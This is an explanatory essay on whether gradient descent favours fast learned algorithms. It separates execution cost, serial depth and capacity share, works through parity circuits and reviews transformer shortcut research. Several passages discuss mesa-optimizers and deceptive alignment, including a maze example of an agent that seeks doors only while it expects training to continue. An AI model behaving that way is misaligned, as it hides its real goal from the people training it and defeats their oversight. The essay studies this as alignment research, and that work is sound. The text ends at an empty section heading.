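# Network Runtime and Algorithm Runtime: How to Check Claims That Training Favours Fast Algorithms

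## The claim that training favours fast algorithms, and the terms it uses

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that developers train instead of writing line by line. The developers set up a structure full of adjustable numbers, and an automatic process tunes the numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody knows in advance what method the finished network will use. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have therefore tried to work out which methods training is likely to produce. One recurring answer is that it tends to produce fast ones. The reasoning usually runs like this:

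1. Running a network costs compute, meaning processor time and energy.
2. Cheap computation has an advantage over expensive computation.
3. So training favours networks whose learned procedure is fast.

People who accept the third step often also conclude that training should favour quick rules of thumb over methods that compare many options. They conclude that it should work against deception too, since a model that schemes has more to think through than one that simply does the task. If these conclusions held, training would bring some safety benefit without extra effort.

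The first step concerns the computing resources the hardware uses each time the network runs, while the third concerns the speed of the procedure the network has learned. These are different quantities, so the argument needs some reason to think that reducing the resources the network uses also makes the learned procedure faster.

### Networks and the procedures inside them

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights, and some constants that the layers add to the sums, are the network's parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and a language model typically runs one for each word or piece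 of a word it writes.

Training mostly relies on gradient descent. The computer runs the network on examples and scores the outputs with a loss function, which gives worse outputs a higher number. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The parameters θ become θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times.

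Many settings of the parameters usually fit the training examples about equally well but behave differently on new inputs. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to end up at some of these settings rather than others. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) expected nearly all training methods to have a bias towards simple solutions. They also mentioned a possible bias towards algorithms that need little time or memory. The claim that training favours fast algorithms is the claim that this second bias exists.

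Networks with the same architecture can carry out different procedures if their weights differ. For example, a small network might have two inputs, *a* and *b*, three units in a middle layer, and one output. Each middle unit computes a sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. With one choice of weights, the three sums are *a* − *b*, *b* and −*b*, and the output adds the first two units' results and subtracts the third. The network then returns the larger of *a* and *b*. With another choice, the first two sums are *a* and −*a*, the third unit does nothing, and the output subtracts the second unit's result from the first. The network then returns *a* unchanged.

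Conversely, two networks can give identical answers by different methods. For example, one might calculate a product while the other looks it up in a stored table. Observing a network's behaviour is therefore not enough to determine how many steps its procedure takes. Hubinger and colleagues made the same point about optimization, which they treated as a matter of internal structure rather than behaviour. Their example was a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no algorithm to do so; the person who designed it did the optimizing.

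### Short programs and fast programs

The idea of a bias towards speed grew out of an older idea about simplicity. The standard measure of simplicity is description length, the length of the shortest specification of a procedure in some chosen language. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) gives the example of a sequence that begins 2, 4, 6, 8. The fifth number could be 10, but it could also be 250, because the formula n⁵ − 5n⁴ − 15n³ + 125n² − 224n + 120 produces the same first four numbers and then 250. Most people would answer 10, which fits the description-length measure because "twice n" is a much shorter rule.

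In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior, a weighting over possibilities before any evidence comes in. For a string of symbols x, the Solomonoff prior is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output starts with x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. This equals the chance that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, prints something starting with x when fed random coin flips. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. Running time does not appear in the formula at all, so a short program that grinds away for a billion years counts for as much as an equally short one that finishes at once. M also has a practical defect, which is that no algorithm can compute it.

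*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) proposed an alternative that takes computation time into account. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), a later overview, describes the contrast as one between the shortest and the fastest way of describing an object. The speed prior starts from the postulate that, if a machine with limited resources generated the data, the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute should be at most proportional to 1/t.

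To get a formula out of this, Schmidhuber used a procedure called FAST, which runs all possible programs in phases. In phase i, FAST executes 2^(i−|p|) instructions of every program p that is no longer than i bits. In phase 10, for instance, a three-bit program gets 128 instructions and an eight-bit program gets four. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before it, and accordingly receives half the weight:

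S(x) = the sum, over phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over programs p that compute x in phase i).

In this form it is hard to see how much speed is worth compared with brevity. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that, up to a constant factor, the same prior is

S(x) ≈ the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p,x) over programs p that compute x,

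where t(p,x) is the number of steps that p takes. The derivation is short. A program first finishes in the phase whose number i is about |p| + log₂ t, so the weight of that phase, 2^(−i), comes to about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying by the program's own factor of 2^(−|p|) gives the result.

So under the speed prior, doubling a program's running time halves its weight, while adding one bit to its length cuts the weight to a quarter. A program ten bits longer than another would have to run about a million times faster to have the same weight, so the prior strongly favours short programs as well as fast ones.

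Filan and colleagues proposed a variant, the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t(p,x), in which a longer program needs less of a speed advantage to match a shorter one. One extra bit reduces a program's weight as much as doubling its running time, so the program that is ten bits longer needs to be only 1,024 times faster. They argued that the variant deserves the name because it shares two properties with Schmidhuber's original. First, the total probability of all strings that no program can compute within time t is at most 1/t. This follows almost directly from the formula, because every program that contributes to such a string has a running time above t, and the factors 2^(−|p|) add up to no more than one. Second, if some program produces the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) contribute a share of the probability that tends to zero as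 n increases. This second property holds only in the limit, so on a short stretch of data a slow program can still outweigh a fast one if it is a few bits shorter.

They also proved bounds on how well such priors predict. A predictor that uses their variant does nearly as well as one that knows the true source of the data, provided that a polynomial-time calculation can estimate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. Over n symbols, the extra expected loss is at most of the order of √(n log n). When the source is deterministic and the loss counts mistakes, the predictor makes about log n mistakes. For Schmidhuber's version they proved a similar bound for deterministic sequences and left the random case open. The known algorithms for computing the priors take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant, and no polynomial-time algorithm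 exists for either.

All of this concerns programs for a Turing machine, where each program has its own running time and t(p,x) has a clear meaning. Neural networks appear once in the early work. Schmidhuber had found a network's weights from a small set of training examples, using a search method closely related to the speed prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that the network generalized extremely well on several toy problems. The method limited the running time of the program that wrote out the weights, not the time that the network, or any procedure inside it, took to answer.

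### What alignment researchers mean by a speed prior

Alignment researchers borrowed the name and stretched it. In their writing, "the speed prior" can refer to a whole family of weightings, each with its own measure of how long a computation takes:

- Circuit size is the number of gates in a circuit of simple logical operations.
- Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.
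- Maximum Turing machine steps is the running time on the slowest input.
- Average Turing machine steps is the mean running time over some specified collection of inputs.

Researchers often combine the Turing machine measures with description length. This is necessary because anyone can pad a program with instructions that never run, so infinitely many programs share any given running time, and weights that depended on time alone could not add up to one. Circuit size avoids this problem because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. But the number of gates is itself a kind of description length, so a prior over circuit size is partly a simplicity prior.

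Which of two computations is faster can depend on the measure. Suppose a circuit has to check whether any of eight bits is a 1, using gates that take two inputs each. It needs seven gates whether they form a chain or a tree, but the chain has a depth of seven and the tree a depth of three. The difference is even greater for a huge table of stored answers, which has a small depth but an enormous size. With Turing machines, a program that takes 10 steps on 99 inputs and 1,000 steps on the hundredth has a maximum of 1,000 and an average just under 20. A second program that takes 30 steps on every input is slower by the average but far faster by the maximum.

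In 2022 a reader of the alignment literature objected to this usage, saying that the Speed Prior was a specific idea dating from 2000, long before alignment was a field. The reader wrote that introducing it as a technique against deceptive AI explained why alignment researchers cared about it, not what it was, and suggested "a speed prior" or "speed priors" for the general notion. A researcher who had helped spread the looser usage agreed that this was probably better, but added that they still pictured Schmidhuber's version by default.

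The complaint is fair, and it concerns more than credit. Filan and colleagues proved their theorems for two particular formulas over Turing machine programs. Sharing the name "speed prior" does not make the theorems apply to a prior on circuit depth, still less to whatever bias gradient descent has. In the broad sense, a speed prior is any weighting over programs or circuits that gives less weight to those that take longer to run. This sense is useful enough if writers say which measure of time they mean.

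### Search, heuristics and deception

The arguments that rely on speed use four more terms. Search is a procedure that generates candidate answers or plans and evaluates them before returning one. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any general method of solving problems.

A heuristic is a rule that goes straight from features of a situation to an answer, without comparing alternatives. Simple heuristics are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The best chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of in 2019 combined learned heuristics with hand-coded search.

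A mesa-optimizer is a learned procedure that itself searches, guided by an objective it represents internally. That objective is whatever training happened to produce, so it can differ from the one the programmers used to score the model.

A model is deceptively aligned when it performs well in training because doing so serves a different goal of its own. Such a model knows enough about the training objective to look better suited to it than it is.

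A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the difference between deception and an ordinary mismatch of goals. Developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead, and if the doors are later blue, it will head for the wrong objects. This is an ordinary mismatch, with no deception involved. A deceptively aligned agent would also want red things, but it would have worked out that its trainers reward reaching doors, and it would go to doors of any colour for as long as it expected training to continue. The speed argument against deception relies on this extra reasoning, which an agent that simply wants to reach doors can skip.

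Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that penalising the learned algorithm for the time it takes should make mesa-optimizers less likely, because it would favour working out good heuristics during training over leaving the model to search whenever it runs. This is plausible, but it only describes what would happen under such a penalty. The cost of the electricity a network uses is not evidence that gradient descent imposes one.

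## How to measure execution cost, serial steps and capacity separately

A claim that training favours fast procedures could concern any of three quantities:

- Execution cost is the arithmetic, time or energy that the hardware spends on running the whole network once.
- Serial steps are the longest chain of operations in the learned procedure in which each needs the result of the one before.
- Capacity share is the fraction of the network's units, layers or parameters that the procedure occupies.

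A procedure can score low on one of these measures and high on another. The parity task illustrates this. Given eight bits, a procedure must return 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's list separately. Hidden units in the feedforward part replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU and written relu(z). The layer then adds weighted sums of the units' results to the list instead of overwriting it, so earlier results stay available to later layers.

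Suppose the network has 12 layers, a list of 512 numbers at each position, and 2,048 hidden units per layer. Eight of the 512 numbers at one position already hold the eight bits, so the network doesn't need attention to gather them.

### Execution cost

Nearly every parameter in a transformer layer is a weight. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. A forward pass therefore takes about 2N floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per token, where N is the number of parameters.

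Each layer of the example has four attention matrices of 512 × 512 weights and two feedforward matrices of 512 × 2,048. That comes to about 3.1 million weights per layer and 37.7 million in all, so the network performs about 75 million operations per token.

The formula omits attention's comparisons between each token and the earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. After 1,000 tokens, it would add about 25 million operations per token. Turning the final list into a score for every entry in a 50,000-word vocabulary would add another 51 million, unless N already includes the weights for this step. In a mixture-of-experts network, where each token passes through only some of the feedforward blocks, N should count only the parameters that the token uses. The number of operations is also an imperfect guide to seconds or joules, because a chip may spend more time fetching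 weights from memory than multiplying them.

In a fixed-compute network, none of these corrections depends on the learned weight values. Even a weight of zero saves no computation, because ordinary hardware multiplies by zero just as it multiplies by any other number.

### Serial steps

Circuit depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output, is one way to count serial steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) sets out rules for doing this with neural networks. A gate may combine two numbers with an operation such as addition or multiplication, or apply a function such as ReLU to one number. Adding up *n* numbers therefore takes a tree of additions about log₂ *n* levels deep.

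Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU.
- The second takes 4, because it also has to add four numbers.
- The output takes 3, a multiplication and another sum of four numbers.

The total is 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined a network's depth as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They required the circuit's size to be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a huge table of stored answers would make any function look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so they calculated upper bounds from the networks' architectures. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 serial steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.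 By the 2N formula, the larger model needs about 27 times as much computation per token, but its bound on serial steps is only 2.6 times as high.

A depth figure also depends on where the counting starts and stops. To measure how much reasoning a model can do without people seeing it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the longest run of serial steps between points that people can read, such as the words the model writes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies this method to a model that produces text by refining it repeatedly. The bound on depth is 23,571 if people can interpret what the model passes from one refinement to the next, and 608,016 if they cannot. In the parity example, the longest run is a single forward pass.

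Under this definition, a slow and a fast way of computing parity get the same number, because the shallowest equivalent circuit depends only on the function. To distinguish between learned procedures, we need to measure the circuit that describes the procedure itself. In the parity example, it is convenient to count each layer (a weighted sum, a ReLU and another weighted sum) as one step.

### Capacity share

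Capacity share is the number of units a procedure uses divided by the number available. The example network has 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 hidden units, so a procedure that uses 14 of them has a share of 0.057%.

Counting layers instead can make the procedure look much larger. If those 14 units sit in seven layers, two in each, the procedure runs through 58% of the layers but leaves 2,046 units free in each of the seven. For most purposes, the unit count therefore better reflects how much capacity the procedure takes from the rest of the network. The layer count matters for any computation that needs the procedure's result, because that computation cannot start until layer eight.

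Both counts assume that we can tell which units belong to which procedure. In trained networks, a single unit often takes part in several computations, so the procedures' shares can add up to more than 100%.

### Why one procedure has no single runtime

The study of parallel computing has long separated two of these ideas. The work of a computation, W, is its total number of operations. Its depth, D, is the longest chain of operations that must happen in order. If every operation takes one unit of time, a single processor needs time W, and an unlimited number of processors need time D. For *p* processors, the time T_p satisfies a bound due to Richard Brent:

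T_p ≤ W/p + D.

The bound holds because we can sort the operations into D levels so that each operation uses only results from earlier levels. A level with *w* operations takes *w/p* units of time, rounded up, which is less than *w/p* + 1. Adding the times for all D levels gives the bound.

Computing the parity of eight bits takes seven XORs, each of which returns 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Like the gates in the earlier eight-bit example, the XORs can form a chain with a depth of 7 or a tree with a depth of 3, and the work is 7 either way. On one processor, both take seven units of time. Adding processors doesn't speed up the chain, but the tree takes four units on two processors, within Brent's bound of 6.5, and three units on four processors.

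So the tree can be anywhere from equally fast to more than twice as fast as the chain, depending on how many operations the machine can run at once. An algorithm has no definite runtime until we specify that number.

### Four ways to compute parity

A layer of the example network can compute an XOR with two hidden units. The sum *a* + *b* of two bits is 0, 1 or 2, and the XOR should be 0, 1 or 0 respectively. A unit that computes relu(*a* + *b*) gives 0, 1 and 2, and a unit that computes relu(*a* + *b* − 1) gives 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the latter twice gives the right answer in every case:

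XOR(a, b) = relu(a + b) − 2 relu(a + b − 1).

At least four procedures for the eight-bit problem fit in the network.

**A running scan** computes the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result with the third bit, and so on. Each XOR depends on the previous result, so the scan uses seven layers of two units each.

**A tree** computes four XORs in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. It also uses 14 units but only three layers.

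**A table** uses a separate unit to recognise each of the 128 patterns, out of 256, that contain an odd number of ones. For a pattern with *k* ones, the unit adds the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, and subtracts *k* − 1. An exact match gives 1. Every wrong bit lowers the total by 1, so ReLU turns all other inputs into 0. The layer then adds up the outputs of the 128 units.

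**A count with a zigzag** starts from *c*, the number of ones. The answer has to go up and down as *c* increases: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on up to 8. Eight ReLU units can draw this zigzag:

relu(c) − 2 relu(c − 1) + 2 relu(c − 2) − … − 2 relu(c − 7).

For example, if *c* is 3, the terms sum to 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. Computing the count takes no extra units, because each unit already begins by taking a weighted sum.

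| Procedure | Serial steps (layers) | Hidden units | Capacity share | Execution cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running scan | 7 | 14 | 0.057% | 75 million operations |
| Tree | 3 | 14 | 0.057% | 75 million operations |
| Table | 1 | 128 | 0.52% | 75 million operations |
| Count and zigzag | 1 | 8 | 0.033% | 75 million operations |

Only the execution cost is the same for all four procedures. Replacing the scan with the tree removes more than half the serial steps and doesn't change the number of units. Replacing the tree with the table removes two more steps but uses nine times as many units. The hardware does the same amount of arithmetic in every case, because all 12 layers run even though the table produces its answer after the first. Saving electricity is therefore no reason to prefer one of these procedures to another.

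The ranking by serial steps depends on treating a layer as one step. With the gates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow, an XOR takes two steps (an addition, then a function of the sum), so the scan takes 14 steps and the tree takes six. The count and zigzag takes four steps, three to add eight bits and one for the zigzag. The table takes 12 steps, twice as many as the tree: one to flip signs, three to add eight numbers, one for the ReLU and seven to add up 128 results. Counting layers is better for judging whether a procedure fits in a given network, because a layer can add any number of inputs at once.

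### Standalone cost

A fourth number, standalone cost, is easy to mistake for the others. It is the computation the procedure would need if someone extracted it from the network, rewrote it and ran it alone. Programmers would ordinarily call this the cost of an algorithm.

Counting two operations per weight gives a rough figure here too. Each XOR uses six weights, so the scan and the tree would each take 84 operations. The count and zigzag would take 144, even though it has the fewest units, because each unit reads all eight bits. The table would take 2,304. These figures also depend on the machine. An ordinary computer could store the table in memory and use the eight bits as an address, so the table would take little more than a single lookup.

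The network performs 75 million operations whether the procedure it implements would take 84 or 2,304 as a separate program. Nobody extracts the procedure during training, so the claim that a heuristic would need fewer operations if run separately is about a different program. Whether training can respond to the other resource demands, through a cap or a penalty, is a separate question.

### The shortcuts that transformers learn

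All four procedures fit in 12 layers because there are only eight bits. With 100 bits, a running scan would need 99 layers, while a tree would need only seven. Experiments on longer sequences can show what a transformer learns when it has too few layers to take one step at a time.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this for finite automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. The parity automaton has two states, even and odd, and each 1 in the input switches it between them. The obvious way to follow an automaton through T symbols is to apply the rule T times.

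They proved that a transformer can always do it in a number of layers proportional to log T, by combining updates instead of states. Each symbol defines a function that maps any starting state to a next state. One layer can merge the functions of neighbouring symbols, the next can merge the merged functions, and so on, as in the parity tree. For many automata, including parity, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. One exception is the automaton that tracks shuffles of five objects, which no fixed number of layers can handle at a reasonable width unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

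These proofs show only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols with the correct state as the label at every position. The models saw at most a few million sequences. Even a two-symbol alphabet allows about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so memorisation could not explain success.

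For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy at some depth. Parity reached 99.8% with two layers. Shuffles of five objects first passed 99% with 13 layers, up from only 52% with eight. But training was unreliable, and the median run on parity with two layers reached just 83%. The depth needed in training did not follow the theory closely. Shuffles of four objects also took 13 layers, though a solution with a fixed number of layers exists for them.

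The learned shortcuts worked much less well on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained models to compute parity on 40-bit sequences in which zeros and ones were equally likely, then tested them with different proportions of ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of ones moved away from the usual 20 or so. The researchers suspected that the models were counting the ones and then converting the count into a parity. This would fail on unusual counts because parity zigzags as the count rises. The model has to learn each bend in the zigzag, and counts that hardly ever occur in training give it few examples to learn from.

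Accuracy also dropped on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, stayed at 100% in both tests.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked more closely at what transformers learn by training language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. To trace the computation, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, restored the model's original internal numbers over the first part of the sequence at one layer, and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model used a step-by-step procedure, the effect of the first shuffle would move one position per layer, whereas in a tree the distance it reached would roughly double with each layer.

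The results matched a tree-like scan. Some models used one throughout, while others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd and then used a similar scan for the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. These models also answered correctly up to about the length they had trained on and failed abruptly beyond it.

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how much training data such solutions need, using more than 200,000 training runs. A six-layer transformer that received only the final answer during training learned the parity of 10 bits from 364 examples, but failed to learn 20 bits even with the largest training set. A recurrent network learned 20 bits from 252 examples. The transformer learned 20 bits from 644 examples when it received the correct running parity at every position,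 the kind of help Liu and colleagues gave.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained a separate model for each sequence length, then divided the total number of examples those models needed by the number one model needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means training at one length helps with others. Recurrent networks scored well above 1 when the training format suited them. Transformers scored about 1 or less, and as low as 0.28 when they wrote out the intermediate results. The models with low ratios were also the ones that failed on longer sequences.

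Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. If so, the shortcuts take fewer serial steps but use a larger share of capacity, much like the table in the parity example. The evidence for this is indirect because the ratio compares numbers of examples, not units.

### A limit on depth or a preference for speed

The shortcuts have far fewer serial steps than the obvious procedure, which needs 100 updates in a row. At one update per layer, a 16-layer transformer has too few layers for that procedure. Any network that succeeded must therefore have learned a shortcut, so these results do not prove that gradient descent favours fast algorithms.

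The restriction arises because results in a transformer's forward pass move only from earlier layers to later ones. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each new state must therefore sit in a deeper layer than the state it depends on, so the number of layers limits how many times the state can be updated in sequence. A recurrent network must instead carry everything it knows about the past in its current state, so it processes the symbols in order. Gradient descent trains both kinds of network, but the number of serial steps depends on the architecture.

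Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, derived the same pattern for a family of tasks that includes parity. To combine *k* elements, a recurrent network can use *k* steps and a deep network can use about log *k* layers. The two-layer networks they analysed need a number of hidden units that grows exponentially with *k*, which shows how having too few layers can force a network to use more units. Those two-layer networks use a polynomial activation instead of the ReLU in the parity example, so the result does not rule out the eight-unit zigzag.

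Two findings are harder to explain by a lack of room. Liu and colleagues gave some transformers a scratchpad where they could write down each state before predicting the next. This made step-by-step tracking possible, but the scratchpad alone did not improve results on longer sequences. The models became reliable only when Liu and colleagues also biased attention towards recent symbols. So the transformers apparently kept using a shortcut even when they had an alternative. This could mean that training favours solutions with few serial steps. It could equally mean that attention spread over the whole sequence is easier to learn than attention to exactly the right place, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

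The other finding is weak evidence against a simple preference for speed. Li and colleagues found that their models used the tree-like scan for shuffles of three objects. The depth of that scan grows with the length of the sequence, although these shuffles also have a solution with a fixed number of layers. If training strongly favoured the fewest serial steps, one would expect at least some models to find the fixed-depth solution. The evidence is weak because that fixed number may not be small, and a tree over 100 shuffles needs only seven layers.

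A better test would use a network with enough layers for either a scan or a tree, as in the eight-bit example, and make the two equally easy to learn in other respects. If training still produced the tree most of the time, that would be evidence that it favours the tree. The experiments on long sequences cannot provide this evidence because their networks had too few layers for a scan.

### Which algorithm a network implements

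We know which procedure the example network runs because someone chose its weights. For a trained network, researchers have to infer the procedure from the weights, and there may not always be a single right answer.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised this doubt in an online debate about deceptive models. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had said that arguments about how many possible models are deceptive should count algorithms, not input-output functions. Belrose suspected that this relied on an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements, and rejected the idea that such facts exist. An algorithm in this sense is something like a Boolean circuit or a Turing machine, not the network itself. If Belrose is right, the claim that training favours fast algorithms is also in doubt, because there may be no fact about how fast a network's algorithm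 is.

The parity example partly supports the doubt. With two bits, the scan and the tree are each a single XOR, relu(*a* + *b*) − 2 relu(*a* + *b* − 1), and the count and zigzag reduces to the same formula. One set of weights therefore fits all three descriptions, and nothing inside the network could show which is correct. With eight bits, the three procedures have different weights and are easy to tell apart.

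Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then applied the standard tests of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from weights. In one test, they looked for a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour. In another, they proposed an algorithm, changed one of its intermediate values, made the corresponding change inside the network, and checked that both gave the same output. Many different parts of the network passed perfectly, and so did both proposed algorithms. A single algorithm could also match several places in the network.

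This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify the algorithm a network runs, though it may be worse in a network this small, which has few intermediate values to check. Méloux and colleagues discussed whether an explanation must be unique, or whether it only needs to predict what the network does and how it responds to changes. Researchers who ask whether a chess-playing network has learned to search face the same choice.

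For claims about speed, the more modest standard is often enough, because one can put an upper limit on the number of serial steps without naming an algorithm. Suppose an experimenter changes the stored value of the eighth bit after layer 3 of the example network. The output stays the same if the network is using the tree, which has already computed the answer, but changes if it is using the scan, which does not read the eighth bit until layer 7. If no such change to any of the bits affects the answer, the network must have finished with them by layer 3, however one describes its procedure.

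The test works in only one direction, because a change that affects the output shows that the network read the bit late, not that it needed many steps. For example, a network could leave all eight bits alone until layer 7 and then apply the zigzag once. Li and colleagues likewise described the patterns they looked for as "necessary, but not sufficient" signs of each algorithm. Their results are good evidence that the models combined shuffles in a tree-like way rather than one at a time, but they don't show that the models ran exactly the algorithm the researchers had written down.

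## How to check whether training can select for the cost in question

Training can keep a cost low only if the cost changes with the weights and something in the training process responds to that change. In a fixed-compute network, where the architecture and input size determine all the arithmetic, execution cost does not change with the weights. The number of serial steps an algorithm uses and its share of the network's capacity do change with the weights, but training may not respond to those changes.

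### Why a constant cost has no effect

Let C(θ) be the cost of a network with parameters θ. A developer could penalise this cost by adding λC(θ) to the loss L(θ), where λ sets the size of the penalty. With learning rate η, gradient descent would then change the parameters from θ to θ − η∇(L(θ) + λC(θ)). If the cost is the same number *c* for every θ, its gradient ∇C is zero and the update is θ − η∇L(θ), the same as without the penalty. The reported loss goes up by λ*c*, but training produces the same network.

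Alignment researchers often reason about weightings over possible networks instead of gradient steps. The result is the same. Given training data D, a Bayesian weighting with a charge for cost is

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ) exp(−λC(θ)),

where p(θ) is the weight of a network before the data come in and p(D|θ) measures how well it fits them. To get probabilities, we divide by the total over all parameter settings. If C(θ) = *c* everywhere, the factor exp(−λ*c*) multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

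p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) exp(−λc) / ∫ p(D|θ′) p(θ′) exp(−λc) dθ′ = p(D|θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D|θ′) p(θ′) dθ′.

So the penalty has no effect, however large λ is. The speed prior that Filan and colleagues proposed behaves the same way. It gives a program p with runtime t the weight 2^(−|p|)/t. If every program takes the same time, the 1/t cancels and only the preference for short programs remains.

Developers can cut their electricity bill by choosing a smaller network, but gradient descent cannot cut it by changing the weights.

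The cancellation does not apply to serial steps. With a charge of λ per step, a three-step procedure would get exp(4λ) times the weight of a seven-step procedure that was otherwise equal. The question is what would impose such a charge. There are four candidates:

| Mechanism | Cost it can act on | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A cap, which rules out procedures above a limit | Serial steps (number of layers) or capacity (number of units) | Longer procedures appear when the limit rises, with no preference among those that already fitted |
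| An explicit penalty, which charges for each unit of a resource | Whatever the penalty measures | A term in the training objective, and results that change with its strength |
| Opportunity cost, the performance lost because one computation uses resources that another needs | Mostly capacity share | Procedures shrink when other tasks compete for the same units, and the effect fades when there is room to spare |
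| A bias from initialisation, weight decay or the optimizer | Depends on the training method | The same architecture and data give different procedures when only the training method changes |

### What a limit on depth rules out

A cap corresponds to a factor that is 1 for procedures within the limit and 0 for all others. The factor is the same for every procedure within the limit, so it cancels among them, just as execution cost does. A cap of 50 steps excludes a procedure that needs 60, but it does not favour one that needs 5 over one that needs 40. If networks with 50 layers regularly learned the five-step procedure, something other than the cap would have to explain it.

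William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with about log *n* bits, where *n* is the input length, a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes this class in terms of circuits whose depth does not grow with *n* and whose size grows at most polynomially. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count in one step.

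Tracking shuffles of five objects, which Liu and colleagues studied, is probably outside TC⁰, and so is graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. But these claims apply to inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers may still handle every input it is likely to receive.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough to solve any problem a finite automaton can solve on inputs of *n* symbols, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for up to about 262,000.

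For graph connectivity, 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers are enough for *n* points, so 32 layers can handle 128. The method first records which points are directly linked, then repeatedly joins pairs of known paths that meet at a common point. Each round of joining doubles the length of path it can detect. To test all the meeting points at once, it needs *n*³ blank tokens in the input, or about 2 million for 128 points, so it takes few serial steps but a very large amount of parallel work.

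Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that widening a transformer is a poor substitute for adding layers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers remains within TC⁰ if its width grows only polynomially with the input length. Even a transformer with logarithmic depth can't work out the output of every circuit, unless two complexity classes that most theorists think are different turn out to be equal.

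An argument that some procedure is too slow for a network therefore has to consider the procedure's best parallel version, if it has one.

To test whether trained networks follow the theory, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track shuffles of five objects, using only shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps. For each network, they measured *n*, the length of the longest sequence on which it stayed at least 95% accurate. The results for different numbers of layers *d* fitted the line *d* = 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8. On this line, going from 6 to 24 layers raises *n* from about 23 symbols to about 310. Making a six-layer network eight times as wide raised *n* only from about 9 to 30.

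This is good evidence that depth caps the number of steps. Like the earlier experiments on long sequences, it cannot show whether training favours fewer steps when the network has more layers than it needs. The slope is not evidence of a strong preference either, since the best networks used 4.8 layers for each doubling of length, slightly more than the 4 in the theoretical construction.

### The Belrose–Hubinger exchange on fixed-size circuits

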